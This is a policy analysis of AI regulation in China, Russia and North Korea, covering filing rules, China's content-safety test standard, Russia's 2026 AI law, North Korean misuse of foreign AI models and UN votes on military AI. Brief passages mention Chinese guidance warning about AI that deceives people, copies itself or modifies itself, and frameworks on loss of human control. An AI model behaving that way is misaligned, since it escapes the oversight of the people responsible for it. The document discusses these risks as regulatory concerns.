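The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has led most of the rule-making, usually with several ministries. It began with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, articles or products a person sees. Since March 2022, companies have had to let users switch off personalised recommendations, and may not use people's habits to charge them unfairly different prices, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI law (解, 任 and 周, 2026). A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also file its algorithm with the CAC and undergo a security assessment.

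Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023. They cover synthetic text, voices, images and virtual people, and they extended the filing requirement to companies that supply the technology. The law firm Han Kun (2023) concluded that both the company that runs an application and the company that supplies its model must file.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without falling under these measures.

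Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata for software to read. Late that year, the CAC acted against missing labels of both kinds and the use of AI to impersonate public figures in live-streamed sales, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*.

Amendments adding AI to China's Cybersecurity Law, one of its main internet statutes, took effect in January 2026. The new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets tasks for the government rather than specific duties for developers. But the amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the law's general duties to 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million.

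The newest measures, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not set out to replace people's social lives or make users dependent, and may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. The measures do not cover customer service bots, work assistants or educational tools. Latham & Watkins also describe separate rules from spring 2026 that require organisations to set up ethics committees if their AI work may pose ethical risks. Some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review.

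China had no general AI law as of July 2026. Latham & Watkins (2023) reported that the State Council, China's cabinet, planned to send a draft AI law to the legislature in 2023. The draft did not appear that year, and the cabinet's legislative plan for 2025 no longer listed one. Regulators have instead kept adding measures for particular uses of AI. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* calls this a "small steps" approach and warns that it may leave gaps when a new use appears before there is a rule for it.

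The lack of a general law also keeps fines low. A Chinese ministry acting without a statute generally can't set a fine above 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. A general law could allow much higher fines, and could also cover developers that train powerful models without offering them to the public.

### One chatbot, from testing to removal

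A company in China that has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot starts with a security assessment, which it can carry out itself. The usual test comes from a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025. Compliance is formally voluntary, but the standard's stated purpose is to support filing and evaluation, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting its chatbot through that process.

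The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are types of content that violate "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Another nine are forms of discrimination. Most of the others are commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, or harms to individuals, such as defamation or loss of privacy. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. The company passes if at least 90% of the sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks.

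The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the chatbot has to give acceptable answers on some sensitive subjects. The standard also covers training data. The company must sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

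Next, the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The company must file the algorithm within 10 working days of starting the service, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, and the CAC then has 30 working days to issue a number or reject the filing with reasons. The provincial filing matters more in practice, because companies normally wait for it before they open a chatbot to everyone. The Hangzhou company risks a fine of up to 100,000 yuan if it skips the algorithm filing. If it launches without the provincial filing and refuses to correct this, regulators can suspend the service.

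By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, had completed the filing, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By 28 February 2026 the total was 796, according to Digital Policy Alert. Another 481 applications had completed a simpler local registration, open to companies that build on a model somebody else has already filed. Every chatbot must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number.

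Once the chatbot is running, the company must label what it generates. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The CAC shares enforcement with the police and the ministries for industry and broadcasting. The labelling rules set no fines, so penalties come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

If the company adds a virtual companion, it must carry out another safety assessment and send the report to the provincial CAC before launch. It must do so again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. According to Latham & Watkins, the assessment covers areas including the ages of users, the handling of training data and the company's response to people in crisis. If a user appears suicidal, for example, the company must step in and notify a guardian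 or emergency contact. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind users how long they have been talking to the companion. App stores must check that the company has completed its assessment and filing before they list the app. Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, and can reach 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm.

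If the chatbot produces illegal content, the 2023 measures require the company to stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. If the company fails to do this, the regulator can issue a warning, set a deadline for corrections and then suspend the service. For a successful chatbot, suspension would cost far more than any of the fines. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

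It is harder to establish how strictly officials apply these rules. In the introduction to its English translation of the standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax all helped to draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) similarly describes Chinese rules as the product of repeated consultation with academics and companies rather than simple orders from the top. Involving companies in writing a test can make it more practical but also easier to pass.

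### Severe risks and voluntary promises

The standard's 31 risks do not include loss of control, help with biological weapons or help with cyberattacks. A catch-all entry for other illegal content could cover instructions for making a weapon, but the standard has no provision for the company to check whether its model has enough knowledge to help an expert build one.

The pass mark also suggests that the drafters had a different problem in mind. A censor may tolerate an unacceptable answer one time in ten, because the censor can delete the answer and order the company to fix the model. A safeguard against biological weapons that failed as often would be useless, because somebody who wanted dangerous instructions could ask ten times.

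In its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, urged developers to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also urged them to watch for the use of AI in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. The document set no tests for these risks. The 2025 standard grew out of it, but the new standard's requirements contain no equivalent passage.

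Chinese institutions have dealt with severe risks mainly in voluntary documents. The most official is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in 2024 and updated to version 2.0 in September 2025. Version 2.0 discusses the loss of human control over AI and the risk that models will spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends safeguards to developers and users but imposes no penalties. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) lists it among the documents in which China has addressed loss of control. People from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to that report, so large Chinese companies are at least familiar with these concerns.

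In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed AI safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect their systems and be more open about their safety work. Regulators cannot fine companies for breaking these promises.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is more detailed. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published it in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. For each danger, developers set a "red line" that a model must not cross and a "yellow line" as an early warning. If a model crosses a yellow line, its developer should strengthen safeguards. If it crosses a red line, the developer should stop development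 or deployment. The framework is similar to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the two organisations acknowledge that international practice influenced it. Other Chinese developers are not required to follow it.

China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that the UK, the US and other governments set up from 2023. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 around the AI summit in Paris, is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It gives foreign governments and researchers somebody to talk to about AI safety, and its members do research and test models. Neither the association nor the UK's institute can order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The UK's institute depends on agreements with developers, but it is a government body with its own staff and budget for testing.

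These documents are strong evidence that Chinese experts and officials have considered severe risks and don't regard them as a Western invention. They give much less indication of what the government would impose on its companies if doing so slowed their progress. TC260's 2024 document became a national standard a little over a year later, which shows that Beijing can turn advice into something firmer. It could do the same for severe risks by adding biological misuse to the list of 31 and setting a much stricter pass mark. The provincial offices, filing system and inspection powers already exist. But the 2024 passage on self-copying AI and weapons has since disappeared, which is a reason not to assume that Beijing will do this.

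### How the duties compare with Europe's

EU and Chinese duties both apply to a large chatbot, but the EU's cover the general-purpose model behind it, while China's cover the AI service offered to the public.

| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market, with heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP | Offering a generative AI service to the mainland public, with heavier duties if it could influence public opinion |
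| Who tests | The developer, which must assess severe risks if the model is above the threshold | The developer, mainly for illegal or harmful content |
| Who sees the result | The AI Office; the public gets a summary of the training data | The CAC and its provincial offices; the public gets the model's name and filing number |
| What authorities can stop | Supply of the model in the EU, usually after launch | The launch, then the service or its listing in app stores |

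The criteria that trigger China's rules matter most for severe risks. The main test is whether a service could influence the public, and the rules on AI companions also count users. A weak model with a large audience therefore attracts more scrutiny than a very capable one with few users. That makes sense for propaganda or emotional dependence, but it takes only one user to misuse a model that can help make a pathogen.

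Training compute is closer to what matters, though it is also a crude measure. Chun and colleagues report that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was a compromise between factions that wanted 10^24 and 10^26, so it reflects bargaining as well as science. More efficient training can also produce a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

China's regulators have more power than Europe's when a model is about to launch, because they can hold up the developer's filing. A European regulator may learn about a dangerous model when the developer notifies it, and then has to show why the model should be restricted or withdrawn. If China required a biological safety test before any chatbot launched, it could enforce the requirement more easily than the EU could under current EU rules.

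Neither China's rules nor the EU's reliably stop a dangerous model while a company is still training it or using it only internally. The 2023 Chinese measures exempt internal research, and the EU's duties mostly depend on placing a model on the market. China's filing rules may also keep a chatbot based on an open-weight model off the Chinese market while people abroad run the same weights without any Chinese safeguards.

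### Foreign influence and political control

The clearest European influence on China's AI rules came through privacy law. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, borrows heavily from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the AI rules build on the Chinese law. For instance, companies need a person's separate consent before they train a model on sensitive personal information, and users of AI companions can copy or delete their chat history. Western-style limits on AI did reach China in this case, although they came from a law that was not mainly about AI.

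Other similarities can't have come from copying Europe's AI rules, because China acted first. Chinese users could switch off personalised recommendations by March 2022, more than a year before the EU's Digital Services Act gave users of large platforms a similar choice. China's labelling rules also took effect almost a year before the EU's transparency rules for AI-generated content. The University of Turku counts labelling among the clearest points of agreement between Chinese rules, EU rules and various US state proposals, but says its scope and execution vary a great deal.

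The companion rules resemble a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. China published its draft in December 2025, two months after California's governor signed that law. Chinese officials may have read it, but they also had their own reasons to act, since AI companions had become popular in China and the government had already limited how long minors could play online games. According to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a CAC official described the rules' aim as the sound development and regulated application of these services.

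The political rules have no close equivalent in the EU or the US. The companion measures prohibit content that spreads "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. The 2023 measures require generative AI to uphold socialist core values. Companies must file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a condition that reflects concern about organised opposition as much as about safety.

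Many of the rules both protect the public and help the state control speech. A hidden label helps a platform warn viewers about a fake video, but it also identifies the company that generated the video, which could help the police trace whoever made a political joke. Real-name registration can deter both fraud and dissent. Beijing wanted these controls for its own purposes, so they will probably last. But those purposes give it no particular reason to accept limits on a model that could design a virus if its output is politically acceptable.

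### Whether "safety" means the same thing

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the EU, the United States and China use the same words about AI while governing different things. They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used software to measure which terms appeared together within a moving 15-word window.

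Their main measure compares how often two words appear in the same window with how often they would do so by chance. If P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and P(x, y) is the share that contains both, the score is:

log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

A score of 0 means the two words appear together no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. In the European texts, "safety" was most closely linked with "health" (0.52). In the American texts, it was most closely linked with "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan* was most closely linked with "stability" (0.24), followed by "evaluation" and "rights or interests".

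Guo and Zhang also looked for the terms with the best-connected neighbours, which they treat as a sign of how each government exercises power. In the EU these were procedures such as conformity assessment, in which a company shows that a product meets the rules. In the United States they were sectors such as education, employment and finance, and in China they were generated content and labelling. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to improve, and China as part of the social order that the state must keep stable.

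The Chinese finding agrees with the country's rules, which concentrate on content, filing and labels. But the comparison of "safety" is weaker than it looks. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so it would probably appear near "stability" more often than the English word "safety" does, even if the two governments had identical aims. "Stability" can also mean reliability rather than social order, as when the 2023 measures require companies to provide "safe, stable, and sustained services" so that people can use them normally.

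The American result is based on very little text. When a 15-word window moves forward one word at a time, a single use of a word falls into 15 windows. By the study's counts, "robustness" and "reliability" each fall into exactly 15, so each word seems to appear only once in the American texts. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy documents may not show how officials apply them, that the study covers only three jurisdictions, and that its texts come from a short period. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so part of the American material describes a policy the government has abandoned.

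Guo and Zhang overstate this evidence when they say such differences make coordination "operationally impossible" through technical adjustment alone. Their results are a good reason not to treat the word "safety" in a joint statement as proof of agreement. But two governments can agree on a specific test without sharing the same idea of safety. Chinese officials could require developers to check whether a model helps with pathogens because an epidemic would threaten social stability, while European officials require the same check to protect public health.

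## What Russia and North Korea have done about AI rules

Russia adopted its first law dedicated to AI in July 2026. The law mainly supports Russian developers and lets the government keep foreign models out of sensitive systems. It does not require anyone to test models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. North Korea has no known AI law. Neither country has trained a frontier model, so the danger from each depends heavily on the models that other countries publish.

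### Russia's law on AI development

The Russian government sent its bill to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 25 June 2026. Deputies passed it at first reading on 7 July and at second and third readings the next day, according to the legal news agency RAPSI. President Vladimir Putin then signed it, and the official legal portal published it on 26 July (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026).

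The law covers large foundation models. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), such a model must have at least 1 billion parameters, suit many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also treats a billion parameters as a sign of a general-purpose model. Russian drafters may have borrowed the figure, but they could easily have chosen such a round number themselves.

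The threshold is far too low to single out dangerous models. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on that much text would take about 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the 10^25 at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Russia's law has no higher threshold with stricter duties, so a frontier model never gets closer scrutiny than a small one because of its size alone.

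What matters more under the law is where a model comes from. A Russian developer can apply for one of two statuses, "sovereign" or "national":

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A Russian company controls every stage | A Russian company sets and can change the essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | None | Allowed under an open-source licence, including other foundation models |
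| Training | The developer must be able to repeat the whole process | The developer may start from a foreign open-weight model |
| Smallest computing cluster, under a draft decree | 4 exaflops | 1 exaflops |

For either status, the Russian state or Russian citizens without a second nationality must control the developer. The model must process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. It must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Putin listed these values, which include patriotism and strong families, in a 2022 decree.

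Developers with either status can receive state support, train on government data and use freely available copyrighted works without the owners' consent. In return, they must keep the model secure, set rules for operating it and maintain enough documentation for somebody to assess its safety. Pepeliaev Group notes that other developers don't have these duties.

The government can also reserve particular uses for sovereign and national models, though in banking it needs the central bank's agreement. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, expect this to affect mainly government information systems, though the list of reserved uses could grow. They say the law does not otherwise ban foreign models.

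The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on the two statuses, developers' duties, labels and copyright take effect on 1 March 2027, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). Organisations that already use other models on that date can keep them until 1 September 2032, even in a reserved sector, if the data stays in Russia. Parliament has not yet set specific penalties for breaking the law.

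### The values check

In November 2026 Russia's digital ministry published draft rules for checking a model's legality and values. The Moscow business daily Коммерсантъ's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* describes the procedure. A developer tests its own model, then sends the results and a description of the model's algorithms, components and training to the Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The developer must also let the institute ask the model any number of questions on any subject.

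If the institute approves, the ministry checks the application and passes it to the security agencies for their agreement, according to the technology news site CNews. A government commission then decides, and the ministry adds the model to a public register.

The ministry expects the checks to cost developers 498 million roubles (roughly $6 million) over six years. It counts 1,490 companies that the rules might affect. If all of them applied, they would pay an average of about 334,000 roubles, which is unlikely to deter a serious developer.

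A tester would also need unlimited questioning to find out whether a model can help design a weapon. Russia could therefore add tests for severe risks without creating a new institution. But the check applies only to developers that want a special status. A Russian company can skip it and still open a chatbot to the public, whereas a Chinese company normally waits for its filing before a full launch.

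### Labels on AI-generated content

News reports disagree on whether the law requires people to label AI-generated content. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) describes labels on audio and visual material as mandatory. Anton Nemkin, a senior Duma deputy, also called labelling mandatory, according to the business site Klerk.ru.

They are wrong about users, because Article 9 only lets people who make audio or visual material with AI add a warning, in a form they agree with the service. AI services must offer this option, and so must websites and apps that carry advertising and users' personal pages, if they have more than 500,000 Russian users a day. According to a legal commentary on Klerk.ru, nobody has to detect AI-generated content or label it on a user's behalf. RAPSI reports that the Duma also rejected an amendment from Communist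 deputies that would have made labels compulsory, so deputies clearly knew they were leaving the choice to users.

Russia's rule is weaker than China's for now, but that may soon change. After the signing, deputies introduced a bill that would require the owners of AI services to label content from 1 March 2027. CNews reported in August that a working group had drafted amendments that would place a similar duty on users.

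### No duty aimed at severe risks

The law comes closest to addressing severe risks in its duty to secure and document sovereign and national models. It does not specify which dangers developers should assess or when they must stop. The government can set requirements to prevent risks in particular industries, as Коммерсантъ reported when the Duma passed the law. The government could use this power to require a test for biological misuse, but its November drafts instead deal with ownership, computing power and values.

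Russia's digital ministry published a stricter draft in March 2026 that would have made developers prevent discrimination and block illegal content, according to the business site RB.ru. It also included compulsory labels and a register of "trusted" models. The government worried that excessive regulation could harm the Russian market, which is only about 2% of the world's. The law that passed in July left out the trusted models and the detailed rules on who is liable for harm. Some of this may return, because work was continuing in July on a separate bill about uses of AI, according to the law firm Firm.One. But even the March draft was mainly about harmful content and unfair treatment rather than pathogens or loss of control.

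*Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) quotes a review by Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch, who complained that the July law was "fundamentally ignoring security issues" and would entrench Sber and Yandex. Her company sells security software, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the text of the law supports her criticism on severe risks.

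Russian leaders talk about AI mainly as a competition. Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs the Duma's information policy committee, told deputies that China, the United States and Russia were the three countries in the race. On 26 November Putin proposed updating the national AI strategy and spreading AI throughout the economy, according to the newspaper Vedomosti. Anton Tamarovich, who studies AI trends at HSE University in Moscow, describes Russian policy as soft regulation through an industry ethics code, with companies' room to experiment depending on how they use AI. He argues that no state can accept the consequences of halting AI deployment. Tamarovich does not speak for the Kremlin, but the law reflects the same priorities.

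### Chinese models and scarce chips

Russia lacks the capacity for the three-way race Boyarsky describes. According to bne IntelliNews, the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian assistants and concluded that all except Sber's GigaChat were built on Qwen, the open-weight model family from China's Alibaba. Such tests are indirect evidence, but Yandex has confirmed in its documentation that it began training its Alice model from the weights of a large Qwen3 model, which took about a tenth of the time that training from scratch would have taken. Sber's developers trained GigaChat themselves but acknowledged that a DeepSeek model had inspired it.

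The category of "national" models is therefore a legal acknowledgment that Russia depends on foreign developers. If the law had accepted only sovereign models, GigaChat might have been the only well-known assistant to qualify.

Sanctions have cut Russian companies off from Nvidia's leading AI chips since 2022. Unofficial imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta, though the true number could be higher because smuggled sales go unreported. Russia's own Baikal AI chips are not due until about 2029, and Chinese suppliers serve their domestic customers first.

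Russian companies have a combined $1.5–2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, bne IntelliNews reports. That is less than half of 1% of the $635 billion or more that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest in 2026, though not all of their investment goes to AI.

Russia could train a large model. The 4-exaflops cluster in the draft decree would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second at full speed. Large training runs often achieve around 40% of full speed, or 1.6 × 10^18 operations a second in this case. At that rate, the cluster would take about 72 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A Russian company with such a cluster could train a model on roughly the scale of the leading models of 2023, but would still be years behind the frontier.

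### AI in the war in Ukraine

AI for drones needs far less computing power. Russia and Ukraine both jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so software that can keep following a target without the link is valuable. In the simpler version, the pilot chooses a target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a more autonomous Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets itself. The service identified the drone's computer as a Chinese-made unit containing an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module intended for robots.

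Investigators can take apart a crashed drone and see which chips it contains, but it is much harder to tell from the wreckage how often such drones chose their own targets in combat. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising the threat and the foreign parts. The claim about the drone's hardware is therefore stronger than the claim about how Russia uses it.

Russia's 2026 law does not restrict this kind of software. A program that recognises vehicles from the air does one job and usually has far fewer than a billion parameters, so it falls outside the law's definition of a large foundation model. Sanctions are less effective against the hardware it runs on than against data centres, because a hand-sized module is easier to smuggle than a rack of servers. Russia has also resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in UN talks.

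### North Korea has no known AI law

Outside researchers had found no AI law or published national AI strategy in North Korea by late 2025. They may have missed one, because the government keeps many laws and party instructions secret. Outsiders learned the details of its 2020 law against foreign culture largely from documents that Daily NK, a news site in Seoul, obtained from inside the country.

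North Korea may also have little need for an AI law like those in the West or China. Such laws mostly regulate what private companies offer to the public. North Korean AI researchers work for the state, and very few citizens can reach the global internet. The leadership can restrict AI with an internal order and exempt the army and state hackers from it.

### What outsiders can observe in North Korea

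The most direct evidence of how North Koreans use AI comes from the companies whose models they use. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that a North Korean hacking group had used OpenAI's models to look up experts on North Korea, draft deceptive emails and get help with basic programming. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used its Claude models to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies. Some of the workers apparently couldn't write basic code or professional English without Claude.

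A company can read the requests sent to its model, so these reports are strong evidence of what the users did. But the company has to infer who the users were from clues such as internet addresses and resemblance to earlier operations. It also sees only its own customers. If a group downloads a model and runs it on its own computer, the developer has no record of what the group does with it.

In 2025 an American judge sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to more than eight years in prison after she pleaded guilty to helping the fake workers. She had kept company laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. The scheme reached 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. The case is firm evidence of the fraud but gives little evidence of how much AI contributed to it.

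Reports on sanctions give less direct evidence. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, South Korea and Japan, estimated in October 2025 that North Korea had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since January 2024. More than half came from one theft from the exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. The amounts are fairly reliable because investigators can follow stolen cryptocurrency on public ledgers, but the attribution rests partly on unpublished intelligence, and all eleven governments oppose Pyongyang. An independent UN panel used to report on the sanctions, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024.

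Hyuk Kim, writing for the website 38 North in 2024, found that North Korean scientists had published AI research on checking whether people wore masks properly, monitoring nuclear reactors and simulating battles. The battle study used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. These papers show that the scientists understood the methods, but not that the army uses them, and military researchers may not publish their best work.

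North Korean state media are the weakest evidence of the country's AI capability. In March 2025 they reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI and had said that drones and AI should be the top priority in modernising the armed forces. The photographs show drones hitting targets, but not whether AI found the targets, pilots guided the drones or crews programmed the locations beforehand. The reports are much better evidence of Kim's priorities, and he had little reason to announce this one unless he wanted foreign governments to believe it.

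There is good evidence that North Koreans use foreign AI in fraud and hacking, but only suggestive evidence that they use their own AI in weapons. None of it suggests that they have trained a frontier model.

### Who could influence North Korea

Western governments have little trade leverage over North Korea because UN sanctions already forbid most of its exports and its purchases of machinery and electrical equipment. Theft also pays better than lawful trade. North Korean hackers stole $2.8 billion in 21 months, or about $1.6 billion a year, while China, the country's main trading partner, recorded only about $350 million in imports from it in 2024. To persuade Pyongyang to give up AI-assisted hacking, other countries would have to offer it something worth several times its lawful sales to China.

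China has more influence over North Korea than any other country does. It accounts for more than 90% of North Korea's recorded trade, and many of the fake IT workers live in China. Chinese authorities could expel them, watch shipments of computers more closely or restrict North Korea's internet connections. China has put pressure on North Korea before, supporting UN bans on its coal and textiles in 2017. But it doesn't want the North Korean government to collapse, and in 2022 it joined Russia in vetoing new sanctions.

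Russia has also gained influence over North Korea, but has less reason to use it for restraint. North Korea has sent Russia shells and soldiers for the war in Ukraine, and the partnership treaty they signed in June 2024 promises cooperation on AI and other sciences. A year later, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia was helping North Korea make long-range attack drones. He has an obvious interest in saying so and did not publish evidence of a factory, but such help would fit the treaty and the two countries' exchange of military aid.

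### How much their refusal would matter

If Russia refused a limit on training frontier models, other countries would lose little at first, because Russian companies lack the computing power to break it. They could eventually match today's models, though, as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need about 6.6 halvings, or nearly four and a half years, to match what the leader can train now. By then the leader would have trained better models, unless a limit had stopped it.

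Copying a published model is much faster. Yandex presented an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen3 in October 2025, six months after Alibaba published the model. A Chinese decision to restrict publication would therefore affect Russian AI more than any promise from Moscow. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their most dangerous models, Russian companies could keep the copies they had but would lose their main source of better ones.

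Russia's refusal to join a ban on autonomous weapons already matters, because Ukraine could hardly accept a ban that didn't bind its opponent, and neither could NATO members that fear a Russian attack.

North Korea's refusal would make almost no difference to such a limit today, because its hackers only need to run models that other people have trained, which takes far less hardware than training them. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at half a byte per parameter, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card, which a smuggler could carry in a suitcase.

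Keeping a model's weights unpublished makes it safer only if the developer can protect them. A thief who stole the weights would avoid the cost of training, and North Korea has some of the world's most successful digital thieves, though nobody has publicly shown that they have stolen a frontier model. Rules that make Western developers secure their weights, like those in the EU's AI Act, reduce this danger whether or not North Korea agrees to any AI rules.

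## How the three states vote and sign on AI internationally

On military AI, the United States now votes with Russia and North Korea more often than China does. In 2025 the United States, Russia and North Korea all opposed UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, on military AI in general and on AI in nuclear command, and China opposed none of them. On civilian AI, China endorses most international declarations, while the United States has rejected several.

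Each of the UN's 193 members has a vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are only non-binding recommendations. A draft resolution on weapons goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, where every member also has a vote, and then to the full Assembly, usually in December. Some delegations miss one of the two votes, so the totals differ.

### The record on military AI

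The table gives UN votes in the order for, against and abstaining. For each summit on military AI, it gives the number of states that endorsed the declaration.

| Text | Result | China | Russia | North Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164–5–8 | Abstained | No | Abstained | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | No | No | Yes |
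| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | No | No | No |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 (committee) | 163–5–9 | Abstained | No | No | No |
| Military AI, 2024 (committee) | 165–2–6 | Yes or absent | No | No | Yes |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Yes or absent | No | No | No |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Did not vote no | No | No | No |
| Summit in The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
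| Summit in Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Summit in A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The votes up to 2025 come from UN records, including the roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2026 count comes from an AFP news agency report in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. AFP dates the vote to October, so it was almost certainly a committee vote.

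Some of China's positions are uncertain because UN summaries usually name only the states that opposed a text or abstained. China probably voted for both general resolutions on military AI, since it rarely misses such votes. It could just as easily have been among the 44 states that abstained on the nuclear command resolution.

The resolutions on autonomous weapons have become more demanding. In 2023 the sponsors expressed concern about an arms race and asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. By 2025 they wanted members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish the elements of a possible agreement, with later negotiations in mind. In 2026 they called for negotiations. Russia voted no every time, even on the request for a report, while China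 always abstained.

Support rose even as the demands grew, from 156 states in the 2025 committee vote (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025) to 163 a year later.

The US position changed with its government. The Biden administration voted for the autonomous weapons texts of 2023 and 2024, and the Trump administration voted against those of 2025 and 2026. The US vote on the general resolution on military AI changed in the same way. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation objected in 2025 that this resolution could lead towards a system of global governance. The resolution's main practical effect was to arrange three days of informal talks in Geneva.

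A no vote can also be misleading. The nuclear resolution demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, even though they had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They evidently objected to something other than that principle.

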